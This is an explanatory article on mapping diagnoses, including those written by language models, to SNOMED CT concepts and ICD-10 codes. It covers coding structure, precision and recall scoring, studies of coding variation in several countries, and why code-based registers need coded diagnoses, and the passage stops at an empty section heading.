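# Mapping diagnoses written by language models to SNOMED CT and ICD

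## Clinical codes and what it means to normalise a diagnosis

A clinical code is a short identifier that stands for a diagnosis, a procedure or some other item in a patient's record. Clinicians write much of the record in free text, where the same diagnosis may appear as "heart attack", "MI" or "myocardial infarction". A person recognises these as one disease, but software that counts patients or prepares bills treats them as three different strings unless someone has attached the same code to each.

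Normalising a diagnosis means mapping it, however it is worded, to the code for the one entry in a standard vocabulary that has the same meaning. SNOMED CT is a terminology of more than 360,000 clinical concepts, made for recording detail in patient records. The ICD is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which governments, hospitals and insurers use for statistics and payment. Coding a diagnosis in either system changes it slightly.

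Large language models now write diagnoses too. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text is likely to come next, and it builds an answer by repeating that prediction, a word or part of a word at a time. When a model writes "myocardial infarction, I21.9", it predicts the code the same way it predicts the words. The code may well be right, but the model does not look it up in a table unless a developer has connected it to one, so it can also write a code that does not exist in the vocabulary.

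### From the note to a SNOMED CT concept

Suppose a note reads "Admitted with heart attack". The mention, meaning the text that names the condition, is "heart attack", which maps to SNOMED CT concept 22298006. Find-A-Code's entry *Myocardial infarction* gives the concept's full name as "Myocardial infarction (disorder)" and lists "Heart attack", "Cardiac infarction", "Infarction of heart" and "MI - myocardial infarction" among its synonyms.

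*SNOMED CT Logical Model*, from SNOMED International, the non-profit organisation that owns the terminology, explains how these parts fit together. A concept is a single clinical meaning with one numeric identifier. The identifier does not describe the disease, but its last digit helps software catch typing errors. Each concept has one fully specified name per language or dialect, worded to avoid ambiguity. Clinicians do not normally see this name in a record. They see a synonym, usually the one preferred in their language or setting. Two concepts may share a synonym, so a program that finds a matching synonym may still have the wrong concept.

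Relationships link the concepts. The most common is "is a", as in "acute myocardial infarction is a myocardial infarction". A concept can have several parents. An infarction of the heart's inferior wall that shows ST elevation (a particular change on the electrocardiogram, or ECG) is a kind of both inferior infarction and ST elevation infarction. Other relationships describe the disease itself. For myocardial infarction (22298006), they give the type of damage, an infarct, and the site, the heart muscle. SNOMED International calls a concept "defined" if such characteristics are enough to distinguish it from similar concepts, and "primitive" if they are not.

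The hierarchy helps people search the records later. HL7's *ValueSet MyocardialInfarction* (2023), a list from a standards body for health data exchange, contains 126 concepts at or below 22298006. They include old infarctions, silent infarctions, and infarctions due to blockage of a specific section of a coronary artery. A researcher who searches for 22298006 and everything beneath it gets all of them without having to think of each wording.

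The first step keeps the disease and drops the clinician's wording. It also drops context, such as the date or a note of doubt, unless the record has separate fields for it. Sometimes the context changes which concept fits best. "Heart attack in 2015" fits 1755008, "Old myocardial infarction", better than 22298006, "Myocardial infarction". The broader concept would still be true of the patient, but it would omit that the infarction is in the past.

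### When no single concept fits

"Father had a heart attack" is a harder case, because 22298006 on its own would give the patient the father's disease. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* solves this by combining concepts, a technique with the name postcoordination. The combined expression starts from "family history of disorder" and adds a refinement:

`281666001 |family history of disorder| : 246090004 |associated finding| = 22298006 |myocardial infarction|`

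A second refinement can state that the relative is the father. The same method can express ideas that have no concept of their own. In the guide's example, a user builds intolerance to histamine from "intolerance to substance" and "histamine". Rules limit which attributes each concept can have and which values each attribute can take. If everyone follows them, software can detect when two expressions mean the same thing, even if one person used an existing concept and another built it from parts.

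Some projects don't combine concepts. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a panel of experts at a Seoul hospital assign SNOMED CT concepts to 2,261 short pieces of clinical text. Where no concept was exactly equivalent, the panel chose the nearest broader one. This is simpler to store and search but loses some detail.

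Countries and organisations can also add their own concepts in an extension. The identifiers for these concepts contain a marker, which makes some of them long (type 2 myocardial infarction is 16837681000119104). The US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), shows a new international release every month. The US edition comes out only in March and September. Because of extensions and different release schedules, a concept can be present in one hospital's copy and missing from another's.

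### From the concept to an ICD-10 code

The ICD sorts diseases into groups. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, is still widely used, although an eleventh took effect in 2022. WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2019), the instruction manual for ICD-10, sets out the principle of using a limited number of mutually exclusive categories that together cover every condition. A disease that is common, or important for public health, should have its own category. Other diseases share categories, and residual categories cover the rest. The manual contrasts this with a nomenclature, which needs a separate title for every known condition, and describes the ICD as "neither intended nor suitable for indexing of distinct clinical entities". It also mentions constraints on using the ICD for billing, though health systems do use it for that purpose.

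An ICD-10 code begins with a letter and two digits, which name the category, and a further digit after the point usually narrows it. I21 is acute myocardial infarction. According to *Chapter IX Diseases of the circulatory system*, in the NHS's online copy of ICD-10, I21 covers infarctions described as acute or no more than 28 days old. A healed infarction goes to I25.2, and one described as chronic or more than 28 days old goes to I25.8. A new infarction within 28 days of an earlier one goes to I22. In hospital data, the age of an infarction is the time from the onset of the attack to admission.

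"Heart attack", with no further detail, maps to the ICD code I21.9, whose entry reads "Myocardial infarction (acute) NOS". NOS stands for "not otherwise specified", and the brackets mean that the code applies whether or not the note says "acute". SNOMED CT concept 22298006 includes old infarctions, so moving from it to I21.9 adds the information that the infarction is not an old one. If a program maps "heart attack in 2015" to the SNOMED CT concept and then picks the ICD code from the concept alone, it may record an old illness as a new one.

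The step also loses detail. I21.2 covers transmural infarction (through the full thickness of the heart wall) at nine sites, including the high lateral wall, the posterobasal wall and the septum, so the site cannot be recovered from the code. HL7's list has separate SNOMED CT concepts for acute infarction at eight of the nine sites.

Many ICD codes have "other" or "unspecified" in their titles. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the rules of the US federal agencies CMS and NCHS for the American version of ICD-10, reserve "other" for cases where the record gives a detail that has no code of its own. "Unspecified" is for records that do not give enough detail to choose a more specific code. Asking the doctor for more detail may therefore allow a coder to replace an "unspecified" code with a more specific one. It will not help with an "other" code, because the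 classification has no code for the detail already in the record.

National versions of ICD-10 can also differ. The German list of I21 codes in *ICD-Code I21*, a page that the non-profit Was hab' ich? provides for the Federal Ministry of Health, has the same six entries as the NHS text. The American version, ICD-10-CM, adds more, including I21.A1 for type 2 infarctions, in which the heart muscle needs more blood than it is getting. American coders must use I21.A1 for these even if the doctor also wrote "NSTEMI", an infarction without ST elevation, and use I21.4 only for type 1 NSTEMIs. The NHS text puts NSTEMIs under I21.4 without distinguishing between the two types, so the code can cover different groups of patients in the two countries.

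| Wording in the note | SNOMED CT concept | ICD-10 (NHS text) | ICD-10-CM (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 22298006 Myocardial infarction | I21.9 | I21.9 |
| Acute NSTEMI, type not stated | 401314000 Acute non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction | I21.4 | I21.4 |
| Type 2 myocardial infarction | 16837681000119104 Type 2 myocardial infarction | no separate code | I21.A1 |
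| Old myocardial infarction | 1755008 Old myocardial infarction | I25.2 | I25.2 |

German outpatient records add a letter to each ICD code. *ICD-Code I21* explains that G marks a confirmed diagnosis, V a tentative one, Z the condition after a confirmed diagnosis, and A a diagnosis that the doctor has excluded. If software strips the letter from I21.9 A, it records a heart attack in a patient who did not have one.

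ICD-10-CM has had 74,879 codes since October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Lee and colleagues count 368,285 active concepts in SNOMED CT, but the comparison is rough because SNOMED CT also covers procedures, body structures and much else that is not a diagnosis. Still, NLM's *SNOMED CT United States (US) Edition* (2026) includes a map from over 142,000 concepts to ICD-10-CM, so many concepts have to share a code.

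Four other names come up often in this field:

- LOINC is a set of codes for laboratory tests and other clinical measurements.
- ICPC-2 is a classification for primary care; SNOMED International has withdrawn its map to it, as NLM notes.
- UMLS is NLM's collection of many vocabularies, which groups terms with the same meaning under a shared identifier (C0027051 for myocardial infarction, as Disease Ontology's *myocardial infarction* records).
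- The OMOP data model is a common database layout that lets researchers run the same analysis on records from different hospitals.

### Linking mentions and coding a hospital stay

People use "automated coding" for two tasks that need different systems and different tests. One is entity linking, in which software finds each mention in a text and links it to a concept. *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* (Hardman, Banks and colleagues, 2026) describes a public data set for this task and notes that the task is sometimes called automated clinical coding, which probably causes some of the confusion. Medical professionals marked about 75,000 mentions in 272 hospital discharge summaries, or roughly 275 per summary. Each answer consists of the note, the mention's start and end positions, and a SNOMED CT identifier.

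The other task is to assign a set of ICD codes to a whole hospital stay, without tying each code to a particular place in the text. CMS and NCHS ask coders to review the entire record to establish why the patient came and which conditions the staff treated. A symptom that routinely accompanies a disease does not get its own code. If a patient with coronary artery disease comes in because of an acute infarction, the infarction is listed first. Each code must also be based on the clinician's statement that the patient has the disease, so a coder may not add a diagnosis of infarction just because a blood result is typical of one.

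Suppose a summary mentions chest pain twice, the current heart attack three times in different words, and an old infarction once. An entity linking system should return six links. An American clinical coder, a person trained to assign the codes, would probably use only two for the same text, I21.9 for the current heart attack and I25.2 for the old one. If the linker misses one of the three wordings, it has made an error, but the list of codes for the stay doesn't change. The list can also be wrong when all six links are correct, if someone codes the chest pain.

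The Seoul project was closer to entity linking, but its texts were fragments with a median length of two words, and nobody had to find the mention first. Even so, 51% of the fragments needed more than one concept. For example, "ESKD on NIPD" needs one for end-stage kidney disease and one for a form of overnight dialysis.

### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators score either task by comparing the system's codes with a reference standard, a set of answers that usually comes from hospital billing or from experts, who do not always agree with each other. Suppose the reference standard for one hospital stay has ten codes. The system assigns eight, and six of those are among the ten.

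Precision is the share of assigned codes that are right: 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of right codes that the software assigned: 6 out of 10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision or high recall alone does not produce a high F1. If a record has ten correct codes, software that assigns only one of them has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. Software that assigns thirty codes, including nine of the ten correct ones, has a precision of 0.3, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.45.

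Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless for judging code assignment. ICD-10-CM has almost 75,000 codes, and nearly all of them are rightly absent from any one hospital stay, so a program that assigned no codes would be more than 99.9% accurate.

A published score depends partly on whether evaluators pool the codes from all records or score each record and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did with their text fragments. Pooling gives more weight to records with many codes. Most scoring methods also require an exact match. If the reference standard has I21.4 and the software gives I21.9, this counts as two errors, a wrong code and a missed one, just as it would if the software had given the code for a broken ankle. Hardman and colleagues also require exact matches for SNOMED CT, ignoring how closely two concepts are related.

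## Why the same diagnosis is recorded in many ways

Two clinicians can agree about what is wrong with a patient and still record different codes. They may word the diagnosis differently, give more or less detail, or work from different lists of codes. The code that brings the right payment may also differ from the one that best describes the patient.

### Synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings

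Synonyms cause little trouble if the terminology lists them all under one concept, as SNOMED CT does for "heart attack". Coding is harder when two concepts have nearly the same name. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Worried" and "Anxiety". "Worried" has the synonym "Anxious cognitions", so someone who searches for "anxious" could reasonably pick either concept. In *CUILESS2016* (Osborne, Neu and colleagues, 2018), two people coded the same clinical notes. For the word "redness", one chose "Erythema" and the other "Redness".

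Readers often have to guess what an abbreviation means. One text used by Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues contained "MVT qd", which was coded as a daily multivitamin. According to the experts who wrote the reference standard, "MVT" stood for mitoxantrone, etoposide and thiotepa, which are cancer drugs. An abbreviation can also combine several findings. Osborne and colleagues' notes included "RRW", for rales, rhonchi and wheezing, which are all sounds a doctor may hear in a patient's chest.

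The same notes contained "Tortous aorta", a misspelling of "tortuous aorta", which means a twisted main artery. A person hardly notices the missing letter, but a program that compares exact strings will not match the two spellings.

### Different levels of detail

Doctors in Sweden can choose between three ICD-10 codes for an acute urinary infection: N10.9 for the kidney, N30.0 for the bladder, and N39.0 if they do not state the site. The site matters because doctors treat bladder and kidney infections differently. *Kodningskvalitet i patientregistret* (Jacobsson and Serdén, 2013), a check of the national patient register for Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, found that hospitals coded nearly four in five inpatient urinary infections in 2011 without the site. Jacobsson and Serdén do not count this as an error. The rules allow the vaguer code, and sometimes the doctor does not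 know the site. But this practice splits patients with bladder infections between N30.0 and N39.0, and N39.0 alone does not show which patients have a bladder infection.

SNOMED CT offers many more levels of detail. *On the Annotation of Health Care Pathways* counts 2,539 terms in it that relate to diabetes. Even so, it can lack the exact level a coder needs. The 2016 release that Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues used had no concept for "classic Hodgkin lymphoma", so a coder had to use the broader "Hodgkin's disease" or guess at one of the narrower types beneath it.

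Sometimes two codings record the same detail in different forms. For "former smoker", one person in that study chose "Ex-smoker" and the other combined "Smoker" with "In the past". Software could not identify the two as equivalent because SNOMED CT did not define "Ex-smoker" in terms of time.

People also drop details by accident. In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders matched these categories to SNOMED CT, and their mistakes included leaving "acute" out of "acute otitis media", a middle ear infection.

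### Several diagnoses on one line

Clinicians save time by letting two diagnoses share a word. "Wounds on the left eyelid and chin" describes two wounds, so the reference standard of Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues has "Open wound of eyelid" and "Open wound of chin". The competing answer was "Open wound of eyelid" and "Chin structure", which records the chin but not its wound, so a later search for chin wounds will miss the patient. The rheumatologists who coded outpatient letters for *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* were told to check every line for more than one finding before looking anything up.

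### Local lists, national versions and software

National versions of ICD-10 add their own codes, such as the American I21.A1 for type 2 infarctions. Sweden adds a letter to the end of some codes. For example, N39.0A means a urinary infection without symptoms, or bacteria in the urine. Software that expects only the international codes may reject N39.0A or shorten it to N39.0, which would record a symptomless finding as an ordinary urinary infection of unknown site.

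The search tool also affects which code people choose, even when everyone has the same codes. In the study by Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues, the tool returned "Chronic intractable pain" only to users who typed an asterisk before "intractable pain". They also cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which three physicians coded with two SNOMED CT browsers. All three agreed on 44% of the codes with one browser and 53% with the other.

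### Codes for care, statistics and payment

When a patient comes to a Swedish hospital only for chemotherapy or radiotherapy, national rules require the treatment to be recorded as the main diagnosis (Z51.1 or Z51.0) and the tumour as a secondary one. To the doctor, the patient has cancer whichever code comes first, but the order matters for payment because hospitals in many countries use the main diagnosis to assign each stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG). Each group covers stays with similar illnesses and costs, and often has a fixed price.

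Jacobsson and Serdén found that 22% of inpatient stays with a recorded cancer treatment broke this rule, meaning that their codes were in the wrong order. The audit used only the register, not patients' notes, so it could not have shown whether any patient was recorded with the wrong cancer or had no cancer. People sometimes quote the figure more broadly, as when *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) says that 22% of the main diagnoses in Swedish hospital cancer care were wrong.

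Regions that paid by DRG gave considerably more money for a stay with the tumour listed first, which could have encouraged that order, but Jacobsson and Serdén thought that many regions had misread the rule. Five regions applied the rule correctly almost every time, and the regions' own audits had found only isolated cases of coding for profit.

Payment also seems to encourage people to record more diagnoses. Swedish hospitals listed 0.7 secondary diagnoses per stay around 2000 and 1.9 in 2011. Where DRGs come in pairs, one with complications and one without, the share of stays in the group with complications rose from about 30% in 2008 to 36% in 2011. Jacobsson and Serdén could not say how much of these increases came from better coding and how much from drift towards higher payments, though they believed hospitals were still recording too few diagnoses.

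A change of definition can have a similar effect on statistics. Among Swedish stays grouped as angina or other chest pain, the share with angina fell from 42% in 2001 to 21% in 2011. The Board had published definitions of both conditions in 1998, and Jacobsson and Serdén thought that its stricter definition of angina had helped change how hospitals coded these patients.

For its *investigation of medical coding practice within the health enterprises* (2017), the Office of the Auditor General of Norway read the records of 600 admissions for pneumonia or hip replacement and recoded them. The admissions came from ten health enterprises, the state bodies that run Norway's hospitals. The audit found the wrong main diagnosis in 41% of the pneumonia admissions. In 16% of the pneumonia admissions, the record pointed to a different main condition. In the other 25%, the patient had pneumonia, but the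 code gave the wrong cause, such as a virus instead of bacteria. Chomutare and colleagues cite this result as "up to 40%" for lung diseases, although pneumonia was the only lung disease in the sample.

The auditors also found no basis in the record for 37% of the other conditions that hospitals had reported for pneumonia patients, or for 58% of those reported for hip patients. Some patients may have had these conditions, but with too little written in the record to justify the code. After recoding, about one admission in four moved to a different DRG, and most departments had a lower total.

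The auditors accept that 600 admissions are too few to judge the whole country, but departments differed widely. Three of the ten that treated pneumonia had the main diagnosis wrong in more than half of their admissions, while the one at Stavanger University Hospital had it right in 80%. When the auditors asked 887 doctors what caused coding errors in their departments, 79% blamed a lack of training, 72% a lack of time, and a quarter short lists of codes that were not updated often enough. Chomutare and colleagues add that Scandinavian hospitals usually leave coding to junior doctors, with medical secretaries checking it, whereas the United States and Britain treat it as a profession with its own training.

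### Conditions that nobody codes

Some diagnoses never get a code. In 2011, 10% of specialist outpatient visits in the Swedish register had no main diagnosis, compared with 0.9% of hospital stays. That left about 1.18 million visits with no clinical information. In the Kalmar region, about one visit in ten had the code R69.9, for unknown and unspecified causes of illness. A program that looks for empty fields would not flag those visits, even though the code gives no information about the patient.

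General practitioners typically record the symptoms of long COVID only in free-text notes, according to *Long Covid symptoms and diagnosis in primary care* (Shah, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023).

*Hospital coding misses half of addiction cases* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that Humphries, Brett and colleagues (2026) compared a British emergency department's codes for 2,256 patients with a reference standard that people had settled by reading the cases. Alcohol, drugs or self-harm played a part in 12.1% of the visits, but the codes showed this for only 6.0%. The codes also showed less overlap between these problems. Patients with at least one had an average of 1.32 according to the reference standard, but 1.07 according to the codes. The study covered a single hospital, and others may code such visits more fully.

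### How far trained people differ

Coding specialists also disagree, so busy doctors with little training in coding can't account for all of the variation. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent the same 319 items to three companies that sold SNOMED CT coding. Each item was a question and its answer from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies. The companies had to code the main idea of each item and could combine concepts to do so. According to Osborne and colleagues, all three companies chose the same main concept for 33% of the items, and the two most similar companies agreed on 44%. Andrews and his co-authors found no significant agreement, even when they defined agreement very liberally.

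*Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding* (Andrews, Patrick and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the companies had expressed the same meanings in different ways, using software that rewrites SNOMED CT expressions in a standard form. Even in standard form, no two companies had equivalent codes for more than 33% of the items. In about half of the comparisons, the software found that the two codings were related, usually because one was broader than the other. These figures probably shouldn't be applied directly to patient records, because questions from research forms on rare diseases may well be harder to code than everyday diagnoses.

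Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues trained two annotators by webinar and a written guideline, then had them work separately through 20 short clinical texts in English. The annotators were doctors or final-year medical students and did not need experience of SNOMED CT. Afterwards, two coding experts wrote the reference standard, which divided the texts into 231 phrases.

| Result for the phrase | Phrases | Share |
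|---|---|---|
| Both annotators matched the reference standard | 50 | 22% |
| Only the first annotator matched | 39 | 17% |
| Only the second annotator matched | 50 | 22% |
| Neither matched | 92 | 40% |

One annotator was therefore right on 39% of the phrases and the other on 43%. They agreed on 67 phrases (29%), including 17 where both gave the same wrong answer.

The researchers then looked for the cause of each disagreement and sometimes found more than one. They attributed 156 to annotator mistakes: misread abbreviations, failed searches and, most often in their view, carelessness such as typing and copying errors. This attribution is partly guesswork because nobody asked the annotators. Gaps in the guideline caused another 38. For example, it did not explain whether "blood pressure" in an instruction to the nurse should be coded as a finding or as something to measure. A further 22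 came from the structure of SNOMED CT, where "malignant lymphoma" is both a disease and an abnormality of tissue. Similar names for different concepts caused 22 more, and features of the language, such as omitted words, caused 9.

All these figures depend on how strictly one compares the answers. Osborne and colleagues' two annotators coded 1,929 difficult mentions, which earlier annotators had been unable to map to any single concept. The two chose exactly the same codes for 52.4% of these mentions. For a more lenient measure, the researchers listed the concepts each annotator chose for a mention, along with every broader concept above them in the hierarchy, and divided the number of concepts on both lists by the number on either. By this measure, the average overlap was 78.2%. For "rightward shift", both annotators chose "Midline shift of brain" but only one added "To the right", which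 scores 0 on exact match and 0.64 on overlap.

Much of the disagreement is therefore between neighbouring concepts. If a researcher searches for a broad concept and everything beneath it, the search may find both neighbours, and then the difference does no harm. It does matter if the search is for one exact code.

Experienced coders also differ when they use ICD-10. Chomutare and colleagues gave 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department to 15 coders, 11 of whom had more than five years' experience. Without software suggestions, their answers matched those of a senior coder for 62% of the longer summaries and 60% of the shorter ones. The senior coder could discuss hard cases with a colleague, but another senior coder might have set a slightly different standard.

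### What a search on one code gets wrong

In November 2020 the NHS released 15 SNOMED CT codes for long COVID. Two were diagnoses: "Ongoing symptomatic disease" for symptoms lasting 4 to 12 weeks, and "Post-COVID-19 syndrome" for anything longer. Three were for referrals and ten for assessments. None of them contained the words "long COVID", even as a synonym, so a doctor who searched for that name would not have found them.

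*Clinical coding of long COVID in English primary care* (Walker, MacKenna and colleagues, 2021) counted how often general practices had used the long COVID codes by 25 April 2021. It used OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing patient records without moving them, and covered 58 million people, about 96% of England's population. Only 23,273 people had any of the codes in their records, and 26.7% of practices had never used one.

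All the practices in the study kept their records in software from one of two companies, EMIS or TPP. The doctors' choice of code varied greatly between them:

| Type of code | Uses in TPP practices | Uses in EMIS practices |
|---|---|---|
| Post-COVID-19 syndrome | 1,187 (18%) | 22,281 (74%) |
| Ongoing symptomatic disease | 1,895 (29%) | 1,094 (4%) |
| Referral (three codes) | 3,206 (49%) | 5,980 (20%) |
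| Assessment (ten codes) | 228 (3%) | 636 (2%) |

Searching only for "Post-COVID-19 syndrome" would find about three quarters of the entries in EMIS practices but fewer than one in five in TPP practices. Adding the other diagnosis would still miss more than half of the TPP entries. Including the codes below the diagnosis in the hierarchy would not help, because a referral is not a kind of disease. The share of patients missed would be smaller, because the table counts entries and some patients had several.

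The software also distorts comparisons between places. London had 55.6 patients coded with long COVID per 100,000 people, and the East of England had 20.3. About four in five Londoners in the study were with EMIS practices, while about four in five people in the East of England were with TPP practices. Within London, the rate was 64.3 in EMIS practices and 15.6 in TPP practices. Walker and colleagues spoke to doctors and both companies without finding a clear reason for the difference between the systems, though they suspected the design of the screens. They did not try to estimate how many people really had long COVID.

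A search on one code can also return people who do not have the disease. In Norway, doctors checked 856 patients whom hospitals had reported to the national patient register with E27.1, primary adrenal insufficiency, but who were missing from the specialist register for that disease. *Medisinsk koding til besvær* (2020), an article in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, reports that 512 of them (60%) had the wrong code. A count of cases from the national register alone would have included all 512. The error rate among all patients with E27.1 must be lower, because the doctors checked only those missing from the specialist register.

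## Why a language model's own wording and codes need mapping

Walker and colleagues could count patients with long COVID only if a doctor had entered one of 15 codes. Much of the software that works with patient records has the same limitation, because it looks for codes on a list and ignores the text around them. If a language model writes a diagnosis in its own words, such software will not find the patient until someone maps those words to a code. If the model adds a code from memory, the software will act on it even if it is wrong.

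### Software that selects patients by code

General practices in England earn part of their income by meeting targets for the care of certain groups of patients under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). Software finds each group either by diagnosis codes from a fixed list or by attributes such as age and sex, as for cervical screening (NHS England, *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26*, 2025). A fully registered patient becomes eligible as soon as the practice records a relevant diagnosis (NHS England, *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27*, 2026). A national service then collects anonymised data from the practices' computers. Its rules rely entirely on SNOMED CT codes, according to a local GP committee's copy of the guidance (Essex LMC, *Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) guidance for 2026/27*, 2026). A patient whose diabetes appears only in a typed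 sentence is therefore missing from the diabetes register and does not count towards the practice's payment.

*Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Audit (CVDPREVENT)* (2020) describes a national audit that takes diagnosis codes, blood pressure readings and other entries from GP records every three months. One group it follows is patients who have no recorded high-risk condition but whose records suggest they may have one. If a doctor typed "hypertension" as plain text instead of entering a code, a patient with high readings might therefore count as undiagnosed.

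Software that reminds doctors to review patients or fills in patients' illnesses also depends on codes. Primary Care IT's *2026/27 Contract Year Template QOF Resources* describes prompts for reviewing patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The prompts appear only if the record satisfies rules that include diagnosis codes. Omron Healthcare's *IM1 SNOMED Coding Map* (2024) lists the codes that its Viso software uses to fill in a patient's other illnesses. Omron warns that Viso will miss entries outside the list and never marks an illness as absent, so a clinician has to confirm that the patient doesn't have it.

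In the United States, diagnosis codes affect how much insurers receive. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, converts the codes into categories of illness (Talby, 2026, *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death*). Each category raises a patient's risk score, and the score sets the monthly payment to the patient's private plan. Talby's company sells software that computes such scores from the full record, so it has an interest in showing the limits of codes.

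An invented code usually has the same effect as a missing one, because it does not appear in any code list. A real code for the wrong disease can do more harm, because it may put the patient on the wrong register, set off the wrong reminders and mislead the next doctor.

### Could a model read the notes instead?

A reasonable objection to mapping diagnoses to codes is that software needed codes because it could not interpret notes, and language models now can. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* gives the difficulty of searching free text as a reason for coding it, but searching free text is now much easier. One could use a model to find patients who have had a heart attack and skip the codes, which are often incomplete.

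A problem list is the running list of coded diagnoses that clinicians keep in a patient's record. Daskivich and colleagues (2018), in *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, found how incomplete these lists can be. They studied 1,596 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1998 and 2004 at two veterans' hospitals in southern California. They calculated each man's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death by adding up points for serious illnesses, once from the clinicians' notes, which they read by hand, and once from the problem list.

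The problem list included only 8% of the heart attacks in the notes, 23% of the heart failure, 46% of the diabetes and 1% of the liver disease. It rarely included a disease that the notes did not support. The average score was 1.1 when calculated from the notes and 0.5 when calculated from the list. The table gives the share of men who died from causes other than prostate cancer within ten years.

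| Charlson score | Deaths, scored from notes | Deaths, scored from problem list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 83% | 58% |

Only the score from the notes predicted death, not the score from the list. The records are old, and clinicians updated the lists as they saw fit, so a well-kept list might do better. One author read most of the notes. A second author read a 5% sample, and the two agreed on 77.5% of the scores.

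This is strong evidence against trusting a neglected problem list but weaker evidence against codes. To score the notes, the reader had to decide which of Charlson's conditions each passage described, which is a kind of normalisation. If someone had entered those conditions on the problem lists, the two scores would have been nearly the same.

Software can do this reading too. *Identifying health conditions in older adults* (2025) used language models trained to find mentions of particular conditions in Finnish patients' notes. The models found 31,987 new cases of falls, while the diagnosis codes recorded 4,090. Patients with incontinence in their notes died at about twice the rate of other patients (a hazard ratio of 1.99), but when incontinence was identified from the codes, it appeared protective (0.65). Talby reports that the Finnish researchers traced this result to the coded group,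 78% of whom were still alive at the end of the study.

Some information is hard to find in codes. ICD codes do not identify people who inject drugs, for example, so *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on discharge summaries from a Sydney hospital.

*Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 20 published rules based on insurance claims. Some cancer drugs cause this lung disease, and drug safety researchers need to know which patients have it. Two lung specialists decided which of 309 cancer patients had the disease. The best rule that did not require a specialist's code flagged 51% of the patients and was correct for about 65% of those. Qwen3-32B, using only the notes, flagged 49%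 and was correct for about 79%. With both notes and claims, Qwen3-14B was correct for every patient it flagged, but it flagged only 24%.

Larghero and colleagues also estimated how this would affect a study of a drug that triples the odds of the disease. With the rule, the odds would appear to rise by a factor of only 1.07, and the study would need about 27,200 patients to detect the effect. With the model reading notes and claims, the factor would be 2.67 and 591 patients would be enough. However, all 309 patients were in the study because they already had a diagnosis code for the disease, so the model was refining a selection made with codes. The claims the models read also consist largely of codes.

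ICD codes sometimes identify patients with a disease better than a language model reading their notes. Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, looked for eosinophilic oesophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet, in 100 patients at Penn Medicine. A single ICD code gave an F1 of 0.91, and GPT-4 Turbo reading the notes gave 0.86. Counting a patient as a case if either method found the disease gave 0.94, although a gain of 0.03 among 100 patients could be chance. The model had done better than the codes in an earlier group of 200 (0.86 against 0.80), but the researchers had tuned its instructions on those patients. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which may read the notes better.

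Reading the records with a language model cost $0.50 to $0.80 per patient. That is less than paying a clinician for the 15 to 20 minutes each record takes, but at $0.50 per record, using a model to answer one question about the 58 million records in Walker and colleagues' study would cost $29 million. Newer models may cost less. Counting the records that contain a code costs almost nothing and gives the same result each time, whereas changing the model or its instructions could change the number of patients on a register even if the patients themselves haven't changed.

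Codes also let organisations share a diagnosis without sharing the notes, which is how the QOF collects its data. In *More Than Words*, Harwood-Jones, who works on clinical vocabularies, also cites the stable meaning of concepts and the hierarchy that links them as benefits.

The objection is a good reason to have models read notes and to stop treating a missing code as proof that a patient is well. It is a much weaker reason to drop codes, because a model that finds heart failure in a note still has to store the diagnosis in a form that registers, reminders and payment systems can use.

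### How a model writes an identifier

Asking the model for the code would be the simplest way to get a coded diagnosis, but language models have difficulty producing correct codes. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, attribute part of this difficulty to tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. A common word may be a single token, but a code is usually split into several, at points that don't follow the structure of the coding system.

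A model might divide 22298006, the SNOMED CT identifier for myocardial infarction, into "222", "980" and "06". It would predict these pieces in order, each based on the text before it. If the full number appeared often in its training text, "06" will probably be much more probable than any other ending. For a rarer concept, several endings may be almost equally probable, including some that do not form a real identifier.

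All ICD-10 codes that begin with I21 mean acute myocardial infarction, so a model that gets only the later characters wrong still has the right disease. The digits of a SNOMED CT identifier do not show which disease it refers to. For example, "Myocardial infarction" is 22298006 and "Old myocardial infarction" is 1755008. A number that is one digit away from a real identifier is therefore not close to it in meaning. The last digit is a check digit calculated from all the others, so the model must either remember the whole number or do the calculation to get it right.

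### What models remember of ICD

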